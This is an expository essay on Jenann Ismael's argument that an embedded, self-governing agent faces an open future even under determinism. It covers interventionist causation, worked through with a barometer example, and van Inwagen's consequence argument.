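# Jenann Ismael on self-governing physical systems and the open future under determinism

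## Determinism, prediction and the question Ismael asks

Jenann Ismael is a philosopher of physics at Johns Hopkins University. In papers and a book that appeared between 2007 and 2025, she argues that people in a deterministic world still face an open future. She grants, for the sake of argument, that the laws of nature are deterministic, so her case does not depend on finding a gap in physics for free choice. She asks what the future is like for a creature who is part of such a world and has to decide what to do next. She concludes that this creature cannot infer her own future from the past, because her actions depend on decisions she has yet to make.

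### Determinism, and two things it is not

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes the laws as mapping the state of the universe at any moment onto its state at any later one. Newtonian mechanics is the standard example. Given the position and velocity of every particle and the forces between them, the equations allow exactly one future, barring some exotic cases. They also work in reverse, so a later state fixes the earlier ones, and Ismael uses this symmetry in her book.

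Determinism relates complete states of the world. *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mary, who looks up on a clear night, notices a bright blue star and stays outside to enjoy it. The starlight entered the solar system only a day earlier, so the state of the whole solar system a month ago did not settle that she would linger. Settling that would take the state of everything within a light-month of her, and settling the entire future would take the state of all of space. It does not follow from determinism that a short list of earlier events, such as an upbringing, a bad night and a missed breakfast, guarantees what a person does this afternoon.

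People often confuse determinism with predictability, partly because of Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 the French mathematician imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one moment, and can analyse all that data. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. This image combines a claim about what follows from what with a claim about what somebody could know, and either can be true without the other. Chaotic systems can obey deterministic laws and still be unpredictable for any finite forecaster, because tiny errors in the starting data grow. Parts of a world without determinism may also be highly predictable. Karl Popper nevertheless defined determinism in terms of predictability in his 1982 book *The Open Universe*, a title Ismael later gave to one of her papers. She holds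 that no part of the world could be Laplace's intellect, even in principle.

Fatalism, a different thesis again, holds that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. A fatalist about an illness sees no point in calling a doctor, since the patient will recover or die either way. A determinist can hold that the patient recovered because somebody called the doctor, and that the call followed from how things stood earlier. Ismael's argument requires actions to be among the causes of later events, which is compatible with determinism but not with fatalism.

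Laplace's image seems to threaten choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the person the demon observes to a marionette unaware of its strings. A demon who knew the state of the world a hundred years before her birth could foresee every belief and action of her life, then watch her live it with a condescending smile. Learning that no such demon exists would be little comfort, since that earlier state would still determine everything she did.

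In *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, Ismael (2007) traces the alarm about determinism to how we read the laws of nature. We know from throwing and pushing things what it feels like to make something move. When we hear that the laws are deterministic, we carry that feeling over and imagine our actions "in the wake of a compulsive force" that started at the beginning of the universe. If there were such a force, it would hardly matter that decisions steer behaviour, because the force would also be driving the decisions.

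Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. The incompatibilists' most discussed argument is the consequence argument, that because the past and the laws of nature are outside our control, whatever they entail is outside our control too. Ismael sides with the compatibilists. In an interview with Andrés Lomeña Cantos about *How Physics Makes Us Free*, she credits Daniel Dennett, who has defended compatibilism for decades, and says that if she adds anything to his discussion, it is a closer focus on the underlying physics.

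Hoefer (2016), in a review of *How Physics Makes Us Free*, argues that quantum physics has not settled whether the world is deterministic. Bohmian mechanics, one of the few coherent ways of understanding ordinary quantum theory, is as deterministic as Newton's physics. It is also unclear how randomness among particles could give a person freedom. Ismael stays mostly with classical physics because people usually take determinism to be the source of the threat to freedom, which makes it the hardest case in which to find an open future.

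### What "the future is open" may mean

The future is open in one sense, called nomological openness, if the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far allow more than one continuation. Determinism rules this out for the world as a whole. Libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe that we act freely, need something like this. According to *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting*, those who count free actions as metaphysically open must be libertarians, because on their view history and the laws cannot already necessitate what an agent freely chooses.

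In a more modest sense, the future is open if nobody knows what is coming. Determinism leaves plenty of this epistemic openness, but the past has it too. Nobody knows how many people crossed a given bridge on a given day in 1650, yet nobody thinks the number is still to be decided. In a 1979 paper that Ismael takes as a starting point, the physicist Roger Penrose observed that the past and future feel different because we feel that we can affect the future and that the past is unchangeable, not because one is harder to guess than the other.

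The remaining kind of openness is practical, meaning that what happens depends on what we do. Determinism is compatible with this. Whether a diner gets soup or fish depends on what the diner orders, however strict the laws are. An incompatibilist can agree but reply that the order in turn depends on the past, so this kind of openness is too weak to be worth having. Ismael's position is interesting because of how much more she thinks practical openness can support.

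Ismael holds that the future depends on an agent's decisions in a way that leaves the agent nothing to find out about it before the agent decides. In 2019 she wrote that this openness is "not only an epistemic openness", and in *The Open Universe* she warns against reading the view in a "too thinly epistemic" way. She compares time with space. When we look out over a landscape, we take it to be a fixed object that comes into view in stages. Most of us instead think of next year as coming into being, and Ismael asks whether this is a mistake or a clue.

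In her later texts, Ismael also reclaims a little nomological openness. According to relativity theory, nothing travels faster than light, and she argues from this that the events that could have reached an agent so far are never enough, given the laws, to determine what happens next. One could accept this argument without accepting the point about dependence on decisions, and vice versa.

### An embedded agent

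The person in this position is an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it represents and acts in. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, explains what this involves by comparing two people. One is a detective who suspects a robbery gone wrong, then the husband, then the butler. Her opinion keeps changing, but the crime has already happened and there is an answer she has not yet found.

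The other person has a chronic condition, and must choose between a lifetime of medicine and a risky procedure that might cure it. She goes back and forth all night, and her picture of the future changes from hour to hour, much as the detective's picture of the crime does. But whether she has the operation depends on what she decides, so she cannot treat it as a fact to be discovered. The detective is also an embedded agent, strictly speaking, but her suspicions have no effect on who committed the crime.

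None of this makes the patient unpredictable. A friend who knows her well may be sure by midnight what she will do. Ismael accepts this, and remarks that her own husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, but she denies that such a prediction takes the choice away. If somebody tells the patient the prediction, she can do the opposite, so a predictor who wants to be sure of being right has to keep quiet. The openness is therefore relative to a point of view, and the operation is open for the patient in a way it is not for the silent friend. Much of the dispute over Ismael's work is about whether we can learn something about the world, as well as about the patient, from openness that is relative in this way.

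### How the argument developed

Ismael developed this position over about eighteen years, alternating between work on freedom and work on time. "Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation" appeared in *Psyche* in 2007, when she was at the universities of Sydney and Arizona. It already contains the embedded agent, the contrast between observing the world and participating in it, and the idea that a decision makes itself true, because whatever I decide, it is then correct that I have decided it. She had spent time in Sydney at the Centre for Time, which the philosopher Huw Price founded, and she has since described much of her work as a footnote to his.

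In the chapter "Decision and the Open Future" (2012), Ismael turned to time. According to its abstract, on the *Determinism, Free Will* page of her website, she tries to find the source of the familiar image of an open future coming into being, and to see whether the image can be given literal content.

Ismael returned to freedom in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), a book for general readers as well as philosophers. According to Hoefer, the first half explains how creatures who make plans and govern themselves can exist in a physical world without souls, and the second half addresses determinism. One chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability*, concerns a person who makes it her policy to defy any prediction announced to her, even one from someone who claims to know all the laws and the initial conditions of the universe. Ismael admitted to Lomeña Cantos that she had not fully understood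 that puzzle. Her 2019 paper in *The Monist* takes it up again and is her most careful text on what determinism does and does not imply.

"The Open Universe" has a 2023 copyright but appeared in a 2024 issue of the *Australasian Philosophical Review*, with eight commentaries. Ismael's reply to them, in the same issue, went online in August 2025. By this point her argument has become an account of time, and she notes in the reply that the word "freedom" does not occur in the body of the article.

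The physicist Carlo Rovelli was the most sympathetic commentator. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, he describes a strictly deterministic chess computer that explores many lines of play before it moves. He writes that the computer's future is "in a very literal sense, open", because it holds a range of possible continuations and the computer's own deliberation helps determine which comes about. Other commentators doubted that Ismael had shown so much.

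### The argument in outline

Across these texts the reasoning comes to this:

1. A person is a physical system and an embedded agent. Her thoughts and decisions are events in the world like any others, and her voluntary movements depend on them.
2. Even under determinism, the route from the past to such a movement runs through her decision. Mood, hunger and the like may influence her by other ways, but for the rest the decision is a bottleneck: earlier events affect what she does by affecting what she decides.
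3. To predict her own action from the past, she would therefore have to predict her decision first.
4. Any prediction of that decision is one more thing she can take into account in deciding, and until the last moment she can overturn it. Ismael calls this interference, her word for cases where the fact represented cannot be settled independently of the act of representing it. Once she has decided, earlier evidence about what she would decide has nothing to add.
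5. More information would not let her get round the decision, because no part of the world can know the world's total state, and nothing less than the total state would do.
6. Her decisions make a difference to what she should expect of the future, and none to what she should believe about the past, because the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one) and so carries records of what has already happened. The future is therefore open for her in a way the past is not: it depends on a decision she has yet to make, and until she makes it she has no settled fact to discover.

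## What makes a physical system self-governing

The argument starts from a person whose voluntary movements depend on her decisions. Most physical systems have nothing like a decision. A river changes course without weighing one bed against another, and it would be odd to say that its future was open for it. So the argument requires an account of what a physical system must contain for it to literally decide. Ismael offered one in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), six years before her book.

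A self-governing system, in Ismael's sense, uses its own stored information, a model of itself in its surroundings, and its decisions to steer its behaviour. A self-organizing system can also look purposeful from outside, but its order arises because each of its many parts responds to what is immediately around it, and nothing coordinates them.

### The ship and its map

Ismael's main example of self-governance is a ship, including its crew, instruments and computers. Nobody aboard, not even the captain, has a plan for the whole ship. Each sailor follows a short script, such as watching one gauge or passing on one number. The ship stays on course because all the information the sailors collect is combined on a map.

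A ship's sailors take sightings and read instruments. The officers combine these readings with their existing map to mark the ship's present position. They compare that position with the destination, work out which direction to take, and order the crew to set the sails and rudder accordingly. The ship's movement changes what the sailors see at the next sighting, so the next readings reflect the effects of the last orders. Ismael calls the process a self-representational loop for this reason. The stages can also run together, so that map and ship continuously adjust to each other, like two pendulums on the same wall that disturb each other's swing.

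The map separates the coastline, which is fixed and the same for every ship, from the marker for this ship's position, which has to move constantly. This separation lets the officers use a survey made years ago, wherever the ship is now. The map could be spread across a computer network instead of drawn on paper, provided that it collects the readings and the orders come from it.

The loop also has to keep running. A clock follows a plan too, but the plan came from a clockmaker who is no longer involved. On the ship, the map and the moving parts affect each other throughout the voyage, so we cannot separate a controller from what it controls.

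Ismael thinks a person works in much the same way. Signals from the senses feed a single model of the body in its surroundings. The model may include anything from the layout of the room to a whole autobiography, and it guides the arms and legs but not the heartbeat or the immune system.

*How Physics Makes Us Free* mainly compares a self-governing system to a corporation. In their review of the book, *Does physics make us free?*, Deng and Landsman quote its definition of self-governing systems, which are in effect complex systems in which a subsystem guides the behaviour of the whole. In a corporation that subsystem is the executive committee. Hoefer explains that the committee has better, though far from perfect, access than any department to what is going on inside and outside the company, and sends its decisions back down to the departments. He adds that a corporation is not conscious,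 so the comparison leaves it unclear what consciousness contributes to human self-governance. The book leaves that question open. A committee also consists of people who can already make decisions, so it is a risky model for explaining what deciding is. The ship is a little safer as a model, since no single person aboard does the navigating.

### Order without a centre

When food runs short, the separate cells of a slime mould gather with nothing directing them and form a stalk with a cap, which spreads spores. The hungry cells give off a chemical, cAMP, and any cell it reaches produces more. The concentration soon varies from place to place, and each cell moves towards wherever it is highest. Ismael gives several other examples, including termite colonies and lasers, in which the atoms synchronise without central control.

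The concentration of the chemical around each cell depends on what all the others are doing, so information about the whole affects the parts here. But nothing gathers this information, combines it with stored information, or works out what to do. Each cell reacts to the chemical in a fixed way.

Ismael distinguishes systems by their response function, the mapping from what happens to a system to what it does. In a termite colony, this mapping hardly changes. In what she calls an adaptive system, it changes slowly, through conditioning. A self-governing system can change it at once, whenever its picture of its own situation changes. For example, an office worker who hears the same fire alarm on two days turns left on Monday and right on Tuesday because she has moved to another floor. Conditioning would be too slow to produce this change, since people don't stay in one place long enough to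 form a habit around it.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation, and it is slow. Reflexes are often better for fast movement, and Ismael cites the quick, reflex-based robots built by Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT. A centre also gives outsiders somewhere to apply pressure. A legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can order the head office to do it instead of visiting every shop. An ant colony has no centre through which outsiders could redirect it.

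A thermostat, an ant colony and a person compare as follows.

| | Thermostat | Ant colony | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | One temperature reading | Each ant senses what is near it | Several senses, combined |
| Stored information | One setting | Scent trails on the ground | Memories, general knowledge, her own history |
| Model that locates the system | None | None | Yes |
| Comparison of options | None | None for the colony as a whole | Yes, for some actions |
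| Central point of choice | A switch, with nothing to weigh | None | Yes, for some actions |
| Perception of results | The room warms and the reading changes | New trails alter what later ants do | She sees and feels what she has done |

A thermostat has a centre and a feedback loop, but the centre does very little. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, cite it as an example of a hard-wired reflex from measurement to action. It switches the heating on at 17 degrees whether or not anyone is at home.

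An ant colony has far more information, but that information isn't combined anywhere in the colony. Ismael remarks that she could follow the ants to some spilled sugar and clean it up. She would be using a pattern that someone watching the whole colony can easily see, but that doesn't guide any individual ant.

A person meets all the conditions, but only for part of what she does. She doesn't govern her heartbeat, or the basic movements that Ismael attributes to lower-level systems linking the senses directly to the muscles.

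### From rocks to planners

In her reply to the commentaries on "The Open Universe", Ismael places self-governing systems on a broader scale of agency. She writes that in the thinnest sense, anything that exists is an agent, whether a rock, a dust particle or a butterfly, because some of what happens is its doing. A rock that rolls downhill and blocks a stream has done something in this sense. We usually require more before we call something an action. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) began from the distinction a person draws between the things he does and the things that merely happen to him, which a rock does not draw.

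Ismael adds further conditions to this starting point. The system's movements must make a difference to events further away. It must also be able to predict the effects of various possible movements and let those predictions guide which one it makes. A system that meets these conditions has agency in the thick sense and can deliberate. Ismael describes deliberation as "the strategic use of interference". She adds the conditions gradually so that no single step looks like magic. She recommends treating information the same way, starting from bare correlation, like that between tree rings and past rainfall, and adding structure until we reach beliefs with a meaning.

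An information gathering and utilizing system, or IGUS, as the physicist Jim Hartle called it, is towards the upper end of this scale. Ismael applies the term to both organisms and artefacts, and stresses that an IGUS needs information to guide its behaviour and free energy, meaning energy that can do work, to keep itself intact. Both are available because the universe is far from thermal equilibrium. Taken literally, though, the phrase also covers a thermostat, which gathers and uses a little information, so self-governance has to mean more than that.

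### A minimal agent and its energy budget

In *Stepping down from mere appearance* (2023), the commentators Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn try to describe the simplest possible physical agent. It has actuators that act on the world, sensors that the world acts on, and a learning machine between them, all driven by a temperature difference. When an actuator acts, it also sends a signal to the learning machine, which predicts the sensation that will follow. If the actual sensation is different, the agent adjusts the learning machine's settings before the next attempt. After enough rounds, the settings encode how sensations depend on actions.

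In *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023) work out the energy exchanges involved in acting, sensing and learning. An actuator does work on the world, which uses up some of the agent's free energy, whereas the world does work on a sensor. An actuator therefore starts in a high-energy state, like a set mousetrap, and a sensor starts in a low-energy one. Learning also uses energy, since each correction to the settings gives off heat.

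Their simplest example is a source that fires one particle at a time towards a small hill. A low-energy particle rolls back and the source recovers it. A high-energy particle goes over the top, and the source loses it along with its energy. At first the two kinds are equally likely. After each loss, feedback multiplies the probability of a high-energy shot by 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the feedback. After N losses that probability is

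p = ½(1 − λ)ᴺ.

With λ = 0.1, ten losses reduce it from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, and fifty reduce it to about 0.25 per cent. The average energy lost per shot falls in proportion. By then, Milburn and colleagues say, the source has learned a causal relation: if it fires a low-energy particle, the particle will probably come back. They also argue that reducing errors in a simple learning machine is equivalent to reducing wasted energy, so the energy loss can guide learning in place of a teacher.

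The model has more than one purpose. Some philosophers explain causation in terms of what agents can bring about, and critics object that this makes causes depend on human beings. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) use a non-human agent to answer this objection in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*. The commentary on Ismael emphasises self-reference. The agent learns about the world by acting on it, so its picture of the world centres on the agent itself. Ismael welcomed the model as a physical embodiment of the relation between representation and the world that contains it, and says she relies on this group's papers in her thinking.

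The model is persuasive about learning but less informative about deciding, because the particle source never compares two courses of action before taking one. Its energy losses gradually change its behaviour, which makes it adaptive rather than self-governing by the standards of the 2010 paper. Its aim of wasting less energy comes from a feedback rule that Milburn and colleagues put in by hand, although they think evolution would favour such an aim. A system that did compare options could use what the learning machine had learned, but their detailed model does not include that step.

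### Price's angels

Huw Price raises a related doubt about Ismael's account in *The practical arrow*, his commentary on "The Open Universe". He distinguishes Enquiry, in which we try to find out whether a proposition is true and fit our beliefs to the world, from Decision, in which we make it true and fit the world to what we want. Some of Ismael's phrasing suggests that an observer who is part of the scene she observes is thereby an agent, but Price thinks that no amount of self-observation turns Enquiry into Decision.

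Price borrows his example from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, in which angels watch over the people of Berlin. In his version, the angels catalogue what happens but have no preferences about the material world and make no decisions about it. He then brings them closer to our own situation in stages. First, each angel sits on the shoulder of one Berliner and tries to predict what that person will do. Next, the angel's presence starts to affect the Berliner in ways the angel cannot foresee, so some predictions undermine themselves. Last, Price imagines a mind related to its own body as the angel is to its Berliner. It forecasts what the body will do, and its forecasts sometimes disrupt the body's behavior, but it never tries to get the body to do anything. He calls this an IGNUS, an information gathering but *not* utilizing system, and suggests that people who have been severely depressed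 may have experienced something close to it.

The IGNUS represents itself and runs into interference, but it has no sense of controlling the future because it has no use for control. If Price is right, interference gives someone an open future in the practical sense only if they can also choose. He presents this as something Ismael takes for granted. Milburn and colleagues also hold that observing is not enough, though for a different reason. A machine with only sensors could find patterns in its records, but it would have to intervene to tell causes from effects with any confidence.

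Ismael replies that the answer depends on what we mean by an agent. She agrees that a deliberating agent needs much more than self-reference, but she prefers to start from the thin sense, in which a thing acts rather than just observes simply by being part of the world, and then add the rest in stages. In her view, the angels lack any connection between what they do and the wider world, while rocks and planets lack the internal organization to use such connections. She adds that people can also decline to take control, as when they follow meditation teachers' advice to watch their thoughts go by.

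Ismael's remark about the angels applies to the ones Price begins with, but not to the IGNUS he ends with. An IGNUS's predictions do affect the world, through its body. It lacks what she says rocks lack, an organization that exploits its own effects. Her account can therefore explain why an IGNUS is not a deliberator, but the explanation has to come from strategic use, the last stage of her account, and self-reference contributes little to it. This explanation is close to the one Price wanted her to give.

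The remaining disagreement between Ismael and Price is partly about wording and partly about the order of explanation. Ismael treats the deliberating point of view as the last piece of a puzzle, whose shape depends on the opportunities that physics provides. Price thinks we have to include the agent's point of view as a separate ingredient, and he uses it again in a second objection, about why we cannot affect the past.

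### More or less self-governing

Ismael says that having a central decision point is partly a matter of degree. She calls self-organization and self-governance strategies that one system can combine. Her examples range from a termite colony to a bureaucracy whose head office tries to regulate every activity. An orchestra falls somewhere between, since its players need only light direction from the conductor. Nearly every real self-governing system leaves most of its work to parts that organize themselves.

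Systems also differ in how much their central control does. One of Ismael's examples is a missile that navigates by GPS. It locates itself and steers towards a target, but somebody else chose the target, and the missile cannot reconsider that choice. Yet she also says that self-governing systems form goals. Her examples are looser than her definition, so whether a missile qualifies depends on which we use.

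Daniel Dennett would take this as a sign that there is no real line. On his view, saying that something has beliefs and goals is a useful way of predicting it, and no threshold separates things that literally have them from things we merely treat as if they did. Ismael answers that the mechanisms differ. Some systems contain a process that represents goals and works out how to reach them, and a termite colony does not. This seems right, since a feature can come in degrees and still be entirely absent from some things, as forest is from some countries. But it settles only the clear cases, not borderline ones like the missile.

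It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour alone how much its centre contributes. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, noticed that the complexity of an ant's winding path comes from the ground, and very little of it from the ant. Ismael concedes in a footnote that we can't test for self-governance by checking whether behaviour is more complex than anything in the surroundings, partly because nobody has a neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is.

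Dennett points out that the brain has no central office. Ismael replies that her claim is about the whole person, and that an army, too, is only particles if we look closely enough. That is a fair answer, but she still needs evidence that people bring their information together before they act. Deng and Landsman complain that the book assumes the comparison with corporations rather than arguing for it, and that it does not discuss cognitive neuroscience. If several partly independent processes in the brain each controlled some of what we do, the picture of a single executive committee would fit us less well than the book suggests.

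It is safer to call particular actions self-governed than to call a whole person self-governed. A patient who lies awake deciding whether to have a risky operation is probably drawing on everything she knows about herself, but she probably isn't when she scratches her nose. Ismael's claim that earlier events can lead to an action only through a decision applies to the operation. It doesn't apply to the scratch, which somebody could predict without considering the patient's deliberations.

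## Whether the laws and the past compel a choice

A patient who weighs everything she knows about herself before agreeing to an operation is governing her own behaviour. But her decision has causes, and under determinism they go back to before she was born. Ferraiolo (2004), in *Against compatibilism*, concludes that such causes "ultimately compel" all our choices, and that we are therefore neither free nor morally responsible.

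In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, Ismael admits that the worry that the laws and the past compel our choices can make most discussions of psychological freedom seem irrelevant. Those discussions explain how a free person differs from an addict or somebody acting under threat, but a force from the early universe would drive all three alike. Ismael thinks the worry rests on a mistaken notion of cause, so her answer depends on what a causal claim means.

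### Seeing a barometer fall and pushing it down

Barometers fall before storms, so a falling barometer is a good reason to take a coat, but nobody can prevent a storm by holding the needle up. The interventionist theory of causation explains the difference. According to Ismael, the theory came out of independent work by Clark Glymour's group at Carnegie Mellon University and the computer scientist Judea Pearl at UCLA, and many philosophers learned of it from James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003).

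The theory describes a situation using variables, which are features that can take different values, and arrows, which run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The storm example has three variables: the air pressure (low or normal), the barometer (falling or steady) and the weather (storm or no storm). Arrows run from the pressure to both the barometer and the weather, but there is no arrow between the barometer and the weather.

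Suppose the pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. Storms follow on 70 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the rest. The barometer falls on 90 per cent of the low-pressure days, and on 2.5 per cent of the others because it is a little faulty. Once we know the pressure, reading the barometer doesn't help us predict the weather any better.

| | Low pressure | Normal pressure | All days |
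|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Days with a storm | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Days when the barometer falls | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Days when it falls and there is a storm | 126 | 1 | 127 |

Storms occur on 18 per cent of all days, but on 63.5 per cent of the days when the barometer falls (127 of 200). The second figure is P(storm given fall), the probability of a storm given that we see the needle fall.

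Now suppose somebody pushes the needle down by hand every morning, whatever the pressure. This is an intervention, a change that sets one variable from outside its usual causes, so that we can credit it with whatever then changes. In the diagram, we erase the arrow from the pressure to the barometer and leave everything else alone. Pearl writes do(fall) for setting the barometer in this way, as opposed to finding it fallen. The two probabilities are:

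P(storm given fall) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635

P(storm given do(fall)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18

Both lines use the same storm rates, 0.7 for low pressure and 0.05 for normal pressure, but weight them differently. Seeing the needle fall raises the probability of low pressure from 0.2 to 0.9, whereas pushing it down leaves that probability at 0.2. Holding the needle steady by hand also leaves the chance of a storm at 18 per cent. The barometer therefore predicts storms without causing them. Lowering the air pressure itself would raise the chance of a storm to 70 per cent, so pressure does cause storms.

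The hand on the needle must not affect the weather except through the needle, and it must not respond to the weather or its causes. If someone pushed the needle down only when the sky looked dark, the needle would again correlate with the weather. These conditions mention causes, and Ismael accepts that the theory cannot define causation in non-causal terms. The theory explains what causal claims imply and how they relate to each other.

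Her 2007 paper gives the example of a news broadcast in which a weatherman forecasts rain and Alan Greenspan, the long-time head of the US central bank, announces a rise in interest rates. The two announcements may be equally reliable signs of what is coming. Firing the weatherman won't prevent the rain, but firing Greenspan might well prevent the rise. This difference matters only to somebody who wants to change events rather than just predict them.

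### Laws that work in both directions

Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that causes have no place in physics. The basic laws relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at other times, whereas a cause is usually local, such as the turn of a car key, and comes before its effect. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that we need causes to tell effective strategies from useless ones. Bad breath and cancer may go together as a matter of physical law because smoking causes both, but mints won't prevent cancer. Ismael thinks both were right, and uses interventionism to explain how.

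The laws let us infer both the past and the future from the present. A puck glides without friction at two metres per second and is now at the ten-metre mark. If nothing touches it, Newton's laws imply that it will be at the twenty-metre mark in five seconds, and also that it was at the zero mark five seconds ago. Nobody thinks that the puck's present position forced it to start where it did. The forward calculation is no different, so it gives us no reason to think that the present position forces the later one.

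An intervention also has to come from outside the system being modeled. A mechanic can vary the fuel supply to an engine because she isn't part of the engine. If we widen the model to include her, her action becomes one more thing to explain, and if we widen it to include the whole universe, nobody is left to intervene. In Pearl's words, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Causal claims therefore apply to parts of the world, and something from outside can always interfere, as when turning the key doesn't start the car because the battery is flat. The laws allow no such exceptions, but they hold strictly only for the world as a whole. Ismael thinks the idea that the past forces my act combines the strictness of the laws with the everyday notion of a cause making something happen, and that we have no right to combine them.

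Her later chapter gives the example of Joe, a trainee mechanic. A rule that gave the engine's state at every moment would let Joe predict its behaviour as long as nothing interfered, but it wouldn't teach him to repair it. To do that, he has to know what each valve and piston would do if he varied its input freely, which the other parts prevent in a working engine. He can't work this out from the engine's overall behaviour, because different arrangements of parts could produce the same behaviour. Ismael concludes that causal facts contain more than the global laws do, and that philosophers have simply assumed that the laws must come first.

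She then applies this to choice. When we decide what to do, we use a narrow model in which our choice is free to vary, and we compare the results. A psychologist may use a wider model in which family, culture and early experience affect the choice. Ismael says that these models don't conflict, just as close and distant views of a building don't, and that which one we should use depends on what we want to do.

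This is only partly reassuring, because Ismael accepts that the wider model is also correct. If intervening on someone's childhood would have changed her choice, then her childhood is among its causes. Interventionism denies that causes push their effects, but it still counts the past among the causes of what we do. Ismael answers that no variable is "really or absolutely fixed", and that there are only facts about what varies when we hold certain other things constant. An incompatibilist thinks that the past is fixed whether or not anyone's model holds it constant, and would still disagree with Ismael about this even if both accepted that causes don't push.

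### What she takes from Hume

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see the second ball move but never see anything that makes it move. He thought the necessity we seem to find comes from our minds, which have grown used to the sequence. Ismael agrees that we project compulsion onto the world. She adds an account of which experiences give us the idea of compulsion, and why a mere spectator would not have them.

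Ismael imagines a parent resting a hand on the console of an arcade game while a child plays on other machines. The parent notices that some of the movement on the screen follows the hand's restless motion, tries the knobs and pedals, and is soon playing. The feeling of making things happen on the screen comes from trying something, watching the result and trying again. We learn to control our limbs in a similar way, and the feeling can extend to a blind person's cane or disappear from a limb that no longer responds. Because the feeling comes and goes with the feedback, Ismael concludes that it has a psychological source and writes that the pushes and pulls connect our ideas, not the events themselves.

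Ismael also keeps more of causation than people usually think Hume did. The question of whether firing Greenspan would stop the rate rise has an answer, and a record of which announcements preceded which events would not settle it. She rejects the idea that a cause coerces its effect, but she thinks we need dependable causal connections to choose effectively, since a decision without reliable results would be pointless.

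A feeling with a psychological source could still be accurate. Seeing a tree also depends on processes in the brain, and the tree is there. So the case against compulsion has to rest mainly on the laws, and philosophers disagree about what laws are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common assumption that laws are "pushy explainers", which make things happen, and cites Tim Maudlin as a defender of this view. Someone who holds it can accept that Newton's equations work in both directions and still insist that the world produces later states from earlier ones. Ismael has shown that the equations do not contain compulsion, but she has not ruled out that it exists.

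### The consequence argument

The consequence argument does not mention compulsion at all. Peter van Inwagen gave it its standard form in 1983, in *An Essay on Free Will*. The version that Ismael answers in *How Physics Makes Us Free*, as Hoefer reports it, goes roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail every truth about the future.
2. The past is not under our control. *(Ismael rejects this premise.)*
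3. The laws of nature are not under our control. *(Ismael rejects this premise too.)*
4. The past and the laws entail our actions.
5. Therefore, our actions are not under our control.

Van Inwagen also gave a formal version, which *No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, sets out in full. "N p" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The argument uses two rules. Alpha is the rule that if p is logically necessary, then N p. Beta is the rule that if N p and N (if p then q), then N q. Let P describe the entire state of the world before there were human beings, let L be the laws, and let Q be the truth that our patient has her operation.

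1. Necessarily, if P and L, then Q. (Determinism)
2. Necessarily, if P, then if L then Q. (Line 1 rearranged)
3. N (if P, then if L then Q). (Line 2 and Alpha)
4. N P. (Fixity of the past)
5. N (if L then Q). (Lines 3 and 4 and Beta)
6. N L. (Fixity of the laws)
7. N Q. (Lines 5 and 6 and Beta)

The patient therefore has no choice about the operation, and the same reasoning applies to anything that anyone ever does.

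Some critics dispute the argument's rules of inference. Thomas McKay and David Johnson described someone who could toss a coin but doesn't. She has no choice about its not landing heads, since tossing it wouldn't have ensured heads, and the same goes for tails. The rules then imply that she has no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, yet she could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response. Ismael's reply doesn't depend on this flaw, because she disputes the premises.

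Ismael has to say more, because the formal argument doesn't depend on the laws compelling anything. "All dogs are mammals" and "Rex is a dog" entail that Rex is a mammal, but nothing pushes Rex into being one. Under determinism, the past and the laws entail a person's choice in the same way. Someone who worries only about this entailment can accept everything Ismael says about Hume, Russell and barometers and still worry.

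### Whether the past or the laws would have been different

Part of Ismael's answer is that the laws and the future also entail what we do now, yet nobody concludes that the future controls us. An incompatibilist will reply that the past is already fixed and the future isn't. That is premise 2, so the symmetry can't refute the argument by itself, but it raises the question of whether physics supports that premise.

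Suppose the patient has the operation. If she had refused and the laws had been the same, the world would have had to be different a hundred years earlier too, though the difference could be tiny. A vast number of microscopic arrangements fit everything anyone could have observed about the past, and some may lead to the operation and others to a refusal. If she had refused, every diary and photograph from before her decision could have been the same, but some particles would have been in slightly different places.

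Hoefer thinks this is the right way to reject premise 2. He writes that our actions constrain the past at a microscopic level without causing it. He defended a similar view in a 2002 paper, which Ismael came across only after finishing her book. By his account, she already accepts statements of the form "if Mary had chosen differently, certain microscopic features of the past would have been different". So she is committed to saying that the past depends on our choices in this sense. This dependence doesn't let us change the past. Nothing that has happened is replaced by something else, and the patient can't choose which particles would have been elsewhere.

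An incompatibilist may object that this is no real ability. A short man could reach the top shelf if he had grown taller, but that doesn't make him able to reach it. One difference between the cases supports Ismael. The man's height stays the same whatever he decides, so he can treat it as given when he plans. The arrangement of particles a hundred years ago would have been different if the patient had decided differently, because by hypothesis only some arrangements lead to each decision. This shows that the past isn't an obstacle for her in the way his height is for him, though it doesn't prove that she could have refused.

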